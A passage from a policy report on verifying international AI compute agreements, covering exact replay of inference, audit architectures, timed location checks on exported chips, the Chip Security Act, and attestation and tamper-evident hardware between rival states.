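- how it divided the model between chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. Switching between two versions of Nvidia's CUDA software changed the model's internal numbers by 1 to 5 per cent, a larger effect than one might expect.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). It exactly reproduced one of the two main building blocks of a small language model on all four. For the other, more complicated block, it matched all 71 million numbers tested. He estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day to a large model would take about three server processors, or at least 30 once the extra computation needed to imitate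 the GPUs is included. A sample of that size would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified 0.1 per cent of its records.

These results are for inference on Nvidia chips. Training more often uses operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya notes that frontier developers already prefer alternatives to these operations for reproducibility, but he did not test training. The imitation program also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models.

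Operators can instead remove the variation at the source. Software that gives the same result for any batch size reduced throughput by about 20 per cent in one earlier version, although DeepSeek claims that the loss in its V4 model is minimal. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server generate text at normal speed, checks the result in a reproducible way, and rolls back when it finds a mismatch. Only the requests that need reproducibility then incur the overhead.

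### MIRI's reference architecture

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* combines traffic recording, random checks and exact replay in one design. Naci Cankaya wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper is a working draft, with questions to outside experts throughout, and nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya also led the work on traffic hashing and wrote the study of exact replay, so the parts fit together well but are not independent evidence that the approach will work.

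An audit of one customer's request would go like this:

1. Devices on the network links hash the traffic as it passes. The operator and the verifier both store the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
2. The operator writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which jobs.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching data into an isolated audit room inside its own data centre, together with the five details needed for replay.
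4. At least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check the hashes and rerun the job.
5. They then check the job against the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
6. If the clusters agree, the room releases a very short result. If there is no problem, this may be just a list of the hashes checked.

If the operator cannot produce data that matches a hash, the operator fails the check outright. If the replay gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job or there may have been a technical fault, so somebody has to investigate. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the room and somebody has to investigate that too.

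Cankaya considers totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, too coarse to reveal covert development, so the system aims to identify every pass through a model. A simple cap on training might not need that much detail. The draft also includes an optional test for spare capacity. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen parts back. If the machine answers quickly and correctly, it has no room for a hidden job. Testing the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, during which they could do no other work.

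The design is meant for existing chips and could, in principle, be built from off-the-shelf parts. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. Whether these targets are realistic depends partly on how much traffic flows in and out of an AI data centre, which is one of his open questions. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the devices have to surround the whole training cluster or tap the very fast links inside it.

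Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the audit room. They let the operator prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. Published estimates of how long a proof takes differ widely. The draft allows 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one request to a 13-billion-parameter model, while Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, based on the same measurement. The longer estimate has a separate proof for every token, while the draft proves the finished text in a single pass. At 803 seconds, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day, which is plenty for random checks.

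### The two pilots

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes two projects that are moving from design to hardware. It is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wiping.

The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the verification, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because the developer of a verification method has an incentive to test it gently.

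Amodo's post gives no results from either project. A treaty negotiator would want the detection and false-alarm rates on real traffic when somebody is trying to cheat. DiFR checks inference, so negotiators would learn more from a successful Amodo pilot about limits on what operators may run than about caps on training.

### Six layers of verification

Most of these methods fit into a broader scheme by Baker and colleagues, who drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews. They describe six layers of verification:

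| Layer | What it would contribute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip did, for confidential analysis | Suppliers that the other side may not trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A comparison of the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, compared with the declared total, plus replay of samples | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted clusters |
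| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of violations from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries find it hard to check |

Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself once fully implemented. A cheat would then have to defeat all six, and the last three could reveal hidden data centres that no device at a declared site would detect. But Baker and colleagues expect that the three technical layers could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. The other three need little preparation and have precedents, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to conceal a violation.

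Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms supports this. He rated how ready each one is and how well it suits different kinds of agreement, and concluded that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. On-chip meters, proof of training and hardware off-switches suit a treaty well but still need research. Domestic regulators can manage with cloud records, identity checks on customers and the power to cut off access, most of which already exist.

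His own ratings soften that conclusion. He also rates physical inspection, coarse power monitoring and chip registries as well suited to a treaty. He classes the first two as deployable now and registries as a near-term prospect. The ratings rest on his reading of published work, without a formal survey of experts, and classified projects may be further along.

### Interfaces that would need a standard

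Two governments could keep their own hardware and software for most of this. They would need common rules wherever one side's output becomes the other side's input:

- **Log format.** Exact replay needs Cankaya's five details in a form that both sides can read, and DiFR needs the random seed. If the operator leaves out a software version, an honest job can look false.
- **Traffic capture.** The parties have to agree on which links to monitor and how many packets go into each hash. If they group the packets differently, their hashes will never match, even for identical traffic. The MIRI draft leaves the grouping open.
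- **Numerical tolerance.** They can require identical bits or set a threshold for acceptable differences. A threshold also needs an agreed list of honest chips and software to calibrate it, and somebody has to update that list when new products appear.
- **Sampling rule.** This covers what counts as one item, how many to check, who generates the random numbers and how many failures justify an investigation.
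- **Secret data.** The parties must decide where the plain data may go, how long the operator has to keep it and what may leave the audit room. Even a failed audit can leak information. A dishonest verifier's machine could deliberately give a wrong answer as a signal and reveal one bit of secret data each time, so the parties would need a limit on the number of faults.

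## Verifying where chips are

A limit on where chips may be is easier to verify than a cap on training, because nobody has to count operations or replay a training job. The verifier can identify a chip by its signed replies, and also needs to know roughly how far away it is. Congress is close to requiring such checks on exported American chips, but no standards body has specified how to do them.

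### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification relies on landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, that time gives the greatest possible distance between the two:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round trip − minimum processing time) / 2

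Suppose the reply takes 20 milliseconds (ms), and the chip needs at least 4 ms of that to produce its signature. The signals then travelled for at most 16 ms. Light covers about 200 km per ms in optical fibre, so the signals travelled at most 3,200 km there and back, and the chip is no more than 1,600 km away.

If the landmark is in Singapore, this rules out the Chinese mainland and even the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. The chip could still be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Bangkok.

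The bound is loose because any delay in the reply makes the chip look farther away. Cables rarely run straight, routers delay traffic, and the chip may take longer than its minimum time to sign. A chip in the next building could produce the same 20 ms. The landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time, but this doesn't remove the delay from indirect cable routes.

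The verifier also has to get the minimum processing time right. Every millisecond of error moves the limit by 100 km. If new firmware cut the signing time from 4 ms to 1 ms, the chip in the example could be 1,900 km away while the verifier still calculated a limit of 1,600 km.

An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look closer is much harder. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 30 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore, about 2,600 km away, including the time to sign. Putting a relay next to the landmark wouldn't help, because the relay doesn't have the chip's key and would have to pass each random number on to Shenzhen.

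A wealthy cheat could instead send signals faster than the verifier assumes. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per ms, so a 20 ms reply could come from 2,400 km away if the whole route were a chain of microwave links. The cheat could also use dark fibre, which is spare cable leased for a customer's own use. Signals travel no faster in dark fibre than in other fibre, so the 1,600 km limit would still hold. But they avoid the usual congestion, so a verifier that had tightened its estimate by assuming normal internet delays would underestimate the chip's distance. The verifier therefore has to choose between a loose limit based on physics and a tighter one that a wealthy cheat could evade.

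More landmarks help because the chip has to be within range of all of them. If a second landmark in Jakarta puts the chip within 500 km, the chip can't be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok. Extra landmarks also let the verifier put a server close to each large data centre, which is essential near a border. The Chinese coast is only about 380 km from Seoul, so a landmark in Seoul can rule out China only if the signals were travelling for less than 3.8 ms. A data centre in Seoul's suburbs could easily meet that limit, but one at the far end of South Korea, on an indirect cable, might not.

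### Cost estimates and demonstrations

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) expects delay-based checks to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method. GPS is far more precise, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that faking them can cost as little as about $200.

According to IAPS, locating any chip anywhere in the world would be useful to regulators but still has unsolved security problems. IAPS says that showing a chip is not in a restricted country is easier, and that this capability is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. It estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

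Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a much higher IAPS estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. At that price, $1 million would pay for 40 servers for one year, so the lower estimate presumably assumes fewer landmarks or rented ones. Even $12.5 million is small compared with the value of the chips. One Singapore company imported 17,544 Nvidia processors worth about $787 million into Malaysia in a single month, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

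According to Transformer, the method has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia H100s, with landmarks running on Google's ordinary cloud service. So existing chips can answer a timed challenge without new hardware. The demonstration doesn't show how many chips in a worldwide system would fail the check even though they were where their owners said, or how well the checks would hold up against an owner who had months to try to defeat them.

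In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways to verify where chips are. Press reports date the study to September 2026. They found that the two best options were ping-based checks, their name for the delay method, and physical inspections, and that pings were more cost-effective. They concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a ping system supplemented by a small number of inspections.

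Inspections are needed partly because a chip can't respond to delay-based checks when it is switched off. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, since Transformer reports that smugglers usually divert chips in transit, often through a third-country shell company that then disappears. A chip that never starts responding is a good reason to investigate, but by then the diversion may have happened months earlier. IAPS suggests using delay checks first and, when something looks wrong, sending an inspector or asking for a live video tour. A video tour costs less than a visit but is easier to fake.

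A second weakness is the signing key. Someone who extracts it from a chip could put a copy on a computer in Malaysia and move the chip to China, and the computer would pass every timing test. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware instead of its key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

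Pings also do not show who is using a chip remotely, which the Commerce Department's November rule tries to control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply a data centre that provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million TPP, the American measure of chip performance. That is about 760 H100s.

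### A mandate before a standard

The scale of smuggling is the main argument for requiring location checks by law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Nvidia, however, told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists was insignificant, a drop in the ocean, according to Infobae.

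Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version required companies to add location verification to export-controlled chips within six months of enactment, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported.

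As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was still not law. But Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, had agreed to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the act had changed very little, so a version from June is probably a good guide to the final wording.

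In that version, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would require the Commerce Department to make exporters secure their data-centre AI chips with a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a country under an American arms embargo, or to any other country that the department names. The following would qualify:

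- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another entity that the department considers reliable
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- anything else that the department finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Under the second option, the attestations come from a company rather than a chip, and an American company can give them only if it keeps secure control of the chips from operation to disposal. A cloud provider that runs its own data centres abroad could therefore comply without using pings.

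The Commerce Department would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on which mechanisms are feasible and affordable, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue the final rule. If the President signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the proposal in late September and the final rule by the end of the year. The department would review the mechanisms again within two years of enactment and could require better ones later.

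ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* quotes the stated purpose of an earlier version, which was to "require the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards with respect to chip security mechanisms". (GeoComply sells location checks.) The June text doesn't require the Commerce Department, NIST or anyone else to write a standard. The department must write regulations, which could include a detailed technical specification but could also repeat the four options and let exporters work out the rest.

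Huizenga's text also limits the initial mechanisms to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", so the department couldn't order exporters to use technology that hadn't yet been invented. The department could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, provided it met some further conditions and gave Congress 30 days' notice with figures to justify the waiver.

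### The industry's case for waiting

The semiconductor industry has made Aarne's argument to Congress in similar terms. According to Transformer, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to hold a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before legislating. In March 2026 the association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (MIT Technology Review, quoted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026).

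The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the trade associations want location checks "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. It calls this a Catch-22, because companies have little reason to deploy the checks worldwide until the law requires them.

Huizenga's text gives the industry part of what it asked for. The Commerce Department would have to study feasibility and cost, and consult chip companies, before writing the rule. But Congress would already have required some form of checking by then, so unless the department used its waiver, the study would mostly affect how exporters complied.

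"Potentially infeasible" is also an odd description of a requirement that exporters can meet by counting chips, as companies already do when they audit their inventories. Auditing hundreds of sites could be slow and expensive, which is a good objection, but the technical doubts apply only to automatic checks.

Accounts differ on how feasible Nvidia thinks it is to locate its chips. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill and has designed computer chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". He told MIT Technology Review that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America. Freedom Bunker relays a Semafor report in which former congressional staff say Nvidia told them in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and would still be easy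 to spoof.

No document supports either account. Outside evidence favours Foster on the narrower question of whether a chip can answer a timed challenge. Independent experts agreed with him in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that the technology was readily available, and the H100 demonstration supports them. Spoofing is a fair concern, which the bill's supporters partly concede. The sponsors' letter of March 2026, from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, says that "no tool is foolproof". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smugglers, who would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

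Another objection is cost. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon recalls a 2020 study of embedding location tracking, which would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, mainly because final programming required secure rooms. An extra $3 would be ruinous for a $2 chip but negligible for the GPUs in the Malaysian shipment, which cost about $45,000 each. Nvidia also already installs a signing key in its GPUs.

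### The security objections

Opponents also argue that a tracking feature could give attackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption chip with a deliberate backdoor for the US government. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in the chip's design, and only one commercial phone included it. Nvidia's chief security officer wrote in August 2025 that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker.

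These warnings apply more to a kill switch than to a ping. Clipper was dangerous because its backdoor let the government listen to private conversations. A chip that answers a ping reveals its identity and rough distance, and cloud customers already request signed replies from GPUs. According to The Decoder, Reuters' experts thought location checks were possible without weakening a chip's security. Still, new firmware can have bugs, and a list of every advanced chip's location would be valuable to a spy or a thief.

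The June text says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, undermine a chip's cybersecurity in any meaningful way or order physical changes to hardware for location checks. But it does not forbid the department from doing so under other powers. According to Infobae, Foster wants to go further next year with a bill requiring every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. Opponents therefore have some reason to think that tracking could lead to remote control, although Congress would have to vote for that separately.

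China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Transformer describes a commercial worry that foreign governments that distrust tracked American chips may buy from Huawei instead. A more secure location ping wouldn't fully remove that worry, because some buyers may object to American officials knowing their chips' location at all.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

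While the industry and the bill's sponsors argued, Nvidia built its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling.

According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI on 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate. These providers must now use it to verify which chips they have and where those chips are, for audits by the Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, and said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

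The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. It also shows that a company can impose a location check on its customers without waiting for Congress or a standards body. But like Nvidia's attestation format, Fleet Intelligence is one vendor's practice, not a shared standard.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the results, because it both sells the chips and supplies the tool that shows whether they have gone missing. The Commerce Department's audits will therefore need evidence that doesn't come from Nvidia. The tool doesn't work on chips whose owners never install it, so an auditor would still need sales records or a chip registry.

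### What a location standard would have to fix

The IETF's draft on geographic results could eventually give verifiers a common format for reporting their conclusions about location. The draft is unfinished, and a common format would not settle how good the underlying measurement has to be.

The **accuracy** needed depends on the rule. To show that a chip in Singapore hasn't gone to China, a limit of 1,600 km is enough. But the November rule on remote access also introduced licence requirements for several countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is only about 25 km from central Singapore, which adds a quarter of a millisecond to a round trip. Ordinary network variation would hide that difference, so a regulator who needed to tell the two places apart would have to send someone. A standard would also have to turn "significant confidence" into numbers,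 such as the share of diverted chips that a check must catch and the share of chips that haven't been diverted that it may wrongly flag.

**Server placement** affects cost and trust. IAPS describes planning a landmark network as a hard problem that would need revisiting as internet routes change. The standard would need to set a maximum distance between a landmark and the data centres it serves. It would also have to specify who may run the landmark, because a dishonest operator could report false times or move the server. The June text calls only for a "trusted" server.

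**Reply frequency** determines how long a diverted chip can go unnoticed. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur replies once a month, its owner could fly it to Shenzhen the day after a check and use it for almost four weeks before it missed the next one. Daily pings would close most of that gap but produce more false alarms from network faults. The text requires "periodic" audits and attestations without specifying how often, and it sets no interval for pings.

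**Offline sites** can't answer pings, and some customers keep their most sensitive machines off the internet. The CAIS Action Fund suggests on-site audits for these machines, which the bill allows. The standard would have to specify how many visits replace a year of pings and what an owner must prove about chips that are in storage or out for repair.

Appeals would matter most to an honest owner whose chips failed because of a bad cable. The June text requires the Commerce Department to allow a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before anyone has to report the failure. It doesn't specify how an owner could challenge a finding of diversion, or who would decide. It also applies the administrative provisions of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempt most decisions under that Act from ordinary judicial review. An owner in Malaysia would therefore have to argue its case mainly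 to the department that had accused it.

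## Attestation between parties who distrust each other

A location ping, like every other attestation described so far, depends on a signing key that the chip's manufacturer certified. A cloud customer can accept that because Nvidia gains nothing by helping a cloud company deceive its customers. A government checking on a rival has less reason to trust the key, because the manufacturer answers to one of the two governments and the operator, which may be cheating, has the hardware in its own building.

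### Two chips and one verifier

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap training runs, and American inspectors collect attestations from a data centre near Shanghai. Some of its accelerators are Nvidia H200s that the operator bought under licence, and Huawei made the rest.

The inspectorate would probably trust Nvidia's certificates. It would worry about the operator, which has years to tamper with the H200s unobserved and needs to extract only one key to start forging reports.

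China would have to take more on trust. Nvidia could certify a key that was not in any GPU, and anyone holding that key could sign a false report that a banned program was running near Shanghai. The signature would be genuine, so China would have no technical means of disproving the report. Nvidia could also revoke the certificates of compliant chips, which would then fail every check. China would also have to trust that the H200s have no hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Even if Nvidia had no wish to do any of this, Beijing could doubt that an American company would be able to refuse an order from Washington.

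With the Huawei chips, the manufacturer, the operator and the government are all on the side under inspection. Huawei could certify 10,000 extra keys and leave them on an ordinary server, which would send the inspectorate 10,000 correctly signed reports while the accelerators did something else. Someone would have to establish that each key was inside an accelerator and nowhere else, because better cryptography wouldn't expose the deception. China would have little to fear from these chips beyond what the reports revealed about its computing.

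A Chinese inspectorate would have the same problem at a data centre in Texas, where the GPUs, the operator and the government are all American. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any verification that relies on features built into AI chips.

### Commercial and treaty threat models

A threat model describes the attackers that a product should withstand. Ansari quotes a RAND study of the H100, which found that the chip's security features were meant for clouds with many customers and "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, Nvidia didn't claim that its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers have shown that physical access can defeat current commercial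 protections.

Petrie and Aarne describe the attackers that other uses would have to withstand:

| Use | Who might cheat | What they could bring to it |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company, in secret | A few trusted employees, because a larger group risks a whistleblower |
| Checking compliance with a treaty | A state, in secret | Hundreds of specialists, and perhaps a part in designing or making the chips |
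| Chips that enforce a treaty's rules themselves | A state, possibly in the open | Thousands of specialists and the country's whole stock of chips |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Outsiders or a rogue employee | Access to a single device, which may be enough |

The paper's example from domestic regulation is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed.

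A state that cheats in secret has to avoid leaving traces. Ansari thinks a government laboratory could defeat individual chips, but that defeating thousands would be economically implausible. He worries more about a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, because it would spread through an entire production run. He therefore argues that treaty hardware should be tamper-evident, like nuclear inspectors' equipment, but need not be tamper-proof.

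Negotiators can make the engineering easier or harder through what they require chips to do. If the treaty only requires chips to provide evidence, inspectors need to be able to detect tampering afterwards. If it requires chips to block forbidden work, each chip has to disable itself before its owner can break into it, because a state can leave the treaty and do so openly.

### Chinese algorithms in TPM 2.0

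China has its own national algorithms for the cryptography that attestation needs. SM2 signs messages, SM3 computes hashes and SM4 encrypts data. China's counterpart to the Trusted Platform Module, the Trusted Cryptography Module, uses these algorithms.

TPM 2.0, also published as the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, lets manufacturers choose among algorithms that include the Chinese SM2, SM3 and SM4. A TPM can keep parallel sets of its add-only registers, one for each hash function. A server could therefore record the same start-up with SHA-256, the usual Western choice, for an American verifier and with SM3 for a Chinese one. Support for the Chinese algorithms is optional, so an agreement would have to require it.

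Rival states can evidently share an attestation standard without sharing a signature algorithm. The specification of China's SM2 algorithm is public, and an American verifier could check an SM2 signature on a laptop. But the verifier couldn't tell whether the key that made the signature was inside a chip.

For accelerators, Huawei researchers have described Ascend-CC, a design that keeps the model and data encrypted on their way to an Ascend chip and attests the task the chip runs. Unlike Nvidia's system, it doesn't require a trusted execution environment on the host processor. But Ascend-CC is a research design, so it doesn't show what the Ascend chips in Chinese data centres can sign. A foreign verifier would also still need certificates and reference values from Huawei.

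### Mutual recognition and security certificates

Under mutual recognition, each government would accept chips that the other had certified. Each would have to accept the other's root keys and testing laboratories, and promise to report revoked keys and new reference values promptly. Each would probably also want to visit the other's factories, because certifying a design doesn't prevent the manufacturer from issuing extra keys.

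The nearest existing arrangement is the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, whose members accept one another's certificates up to a modest level of assurance. The United States is a member. China is not, although it has adopted the criteria as a national standard. The American rule for H200 exports excludes any laboratory under Chinese control, which suggests that the two countries are far from trusting each other's tests.

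A Common Criteria certificate confirms that a laboratory has evaluated a product against the vendor's security claims, which come with assumptions. If the vendor assumes a locked server room with honest staff, the certificate doesn't cover a server whose owner is the attacker. Evaluators can test against a hostile owner, and smart cards routinely earn certificates for resisting the people who hold them. But the most demanding tests are for an attacker with "high" potential, which evaluators score on time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access and equipment. The scale has no grade for resisting a government with its own chip laboratory and the manufacturer's help.

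FIPS 140-3 is an American standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and encrypt data. It has four levels. At level 2, a module must show signs of tampering. At level 4, it must detect intrusion from any direction and respond, for example by erasing its keys. The levels specify features and tests rather than the budget of the attacker a module must resist. A certificate for a GPU's security processor also wouldn't cover the work that the rest of the GPU does. China's SM2, SM3 and SM4 algorithms aren't on the standard's approved list, so a chip for both the American and Chinese markets would need two sets of cryptography and two national certificates.

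Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4 in April 2025, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. They consider it unclear whether the four would withstand an attack by a state, and think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They couldn't estimate what defeating them would cost per device.

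Certification under either scheme often takes a year or more from the start of laboratory testing. Chipmakers release a new generation of accelerators every year or two, so a product could be going out of date by the time it is certified.

### Open designs and joint inspection

Much of the published work on remedies comes from the designers of FlexHEG, including Aarne. FlexHEG is a plan to seal an accelerator in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the whole design open source so that a rival's engineers could examine it.

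In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) prefer not to rely on existing commercial security features for international use. Chipmakers compromise on security testing to release products quickly, and buyers can't easily notice. Open projects such as Caliptra offer a better starting point.

Even an open design can hide a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that engineers from both sides design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to one another. Joint design would be especially useful for the enclosure, because physical protection is less mature than cryptography and engineers can't prove mathematically that it works.

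The factory then has to build what the engineers agreed on. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each bloc in the plants, send chips to randomly chosen testing sites, and take about one finished device in 1,000 for thorough testing, which could include detailed imaging of the chip. The chance of selecting at least one compromised device is 63 per cent if there are 1,000 of them, but less than 10 per cent if there are 100, and testers might not recognise a compromised device even if they select it. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files among the problems that still need research.

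Sampling therefore protects a cap on training much better than it protects a model's weights, because a cheat would need thousands of chips to evade the cap, while a thief might extract the weights through one. Assigning devices to customers at random would also help, because a state that had compromised one batch couldn't arrange to buy it.

None of this helps with accelerators made before inspectors arrived at the factories. Petrie and colleagues would use these chips as a stopgap, take samples apart to compare them with the manufacturer's documents, and fix the flaws in the next generation.

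Aarne and Petrie likewise expect a new international body to start with a "better-than-nothing interim standard" and develop a permanent one later. States would need some kind of agreement to create that body, so the precise standard would come after the first agreement. This order is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Aarne's claim that agreements need precise standards.

### Several signatures

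If there is only one signing authority, a single government may be able to produce a false result. The FlexHEG design spreads that power among several parties in three places.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list of genuine keys, and that outsiders check the lists for consistency. If Huawei certified 10,000 extra keys, they would be missing from the American list. This works only if both sides had people in the factory when the chips received their keys.

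Firmware updates could require signatures from at least k of n parties. If both of two governments have to sign, neither can impose a new rule alone, but either can block an urgent security fix. With two signatures out of three, no single party has a veto, but any two can outvote the third. The designers also discuss a permanent fallback version that no government could revoke, but if a flaw were later found in it, nobody could force operators to replace it.

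The monitoring hardware could come from more than one country. Aarne and Petrie describe an accelerator with two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. They give a rise in overhead from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost as an example of a tolerable increase. But either bloc could shut down the other's accelerators by making its own processor disagree. A majority vote among three processors would reduce that risk, if the parties could agree on who makes the third.

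Shutting down chips is also the main political difficulty. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist any system that lets a few chip-producing states disable those chips remotely. Petrie and colleagues point out that a version of FlexHEG that verifies but can't block anything would give states no new coercive power.

### Tamper-evident enclosures

An enclosure protects the accelerator and the guarantee processor from the operator. Tamper-evident enclosures could use seals and cameras like those that monitor nuclear material. Some Cold War seals apparently proved breakable, but an operator would struggle to open a large share of the enclosures in a data centre unnoticed. Another method derives the chip's signing key from physical irregularities in the enclosure wall, so breaking the wall destroys the key.

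A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, and usually a battery to keep them running when the power is off. If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its keys or permanently disables the accelerator. A false alarm could destroy a GPU worth tens of thousands of dollars.

Heat and repairs make both kinds harder to build for AI chips than for the small security modules that have them now. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall. Accelerators also break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and blamed hardware for 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. If technicians have to open an enclosure for every repair, an operator can disguise tampering as maintenance. Spare accelerators inside each enclosure would let it stay closed longer, at extra cost.

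Petrie and colleagues say that governments often can't mandate such features because applicable standards, such as one for tamper protection suited to AI chips, don't exist. This supports the narrow form of Aarne's claim, which is about mandates for the technology itself.

### How FlexHEG would count a training run

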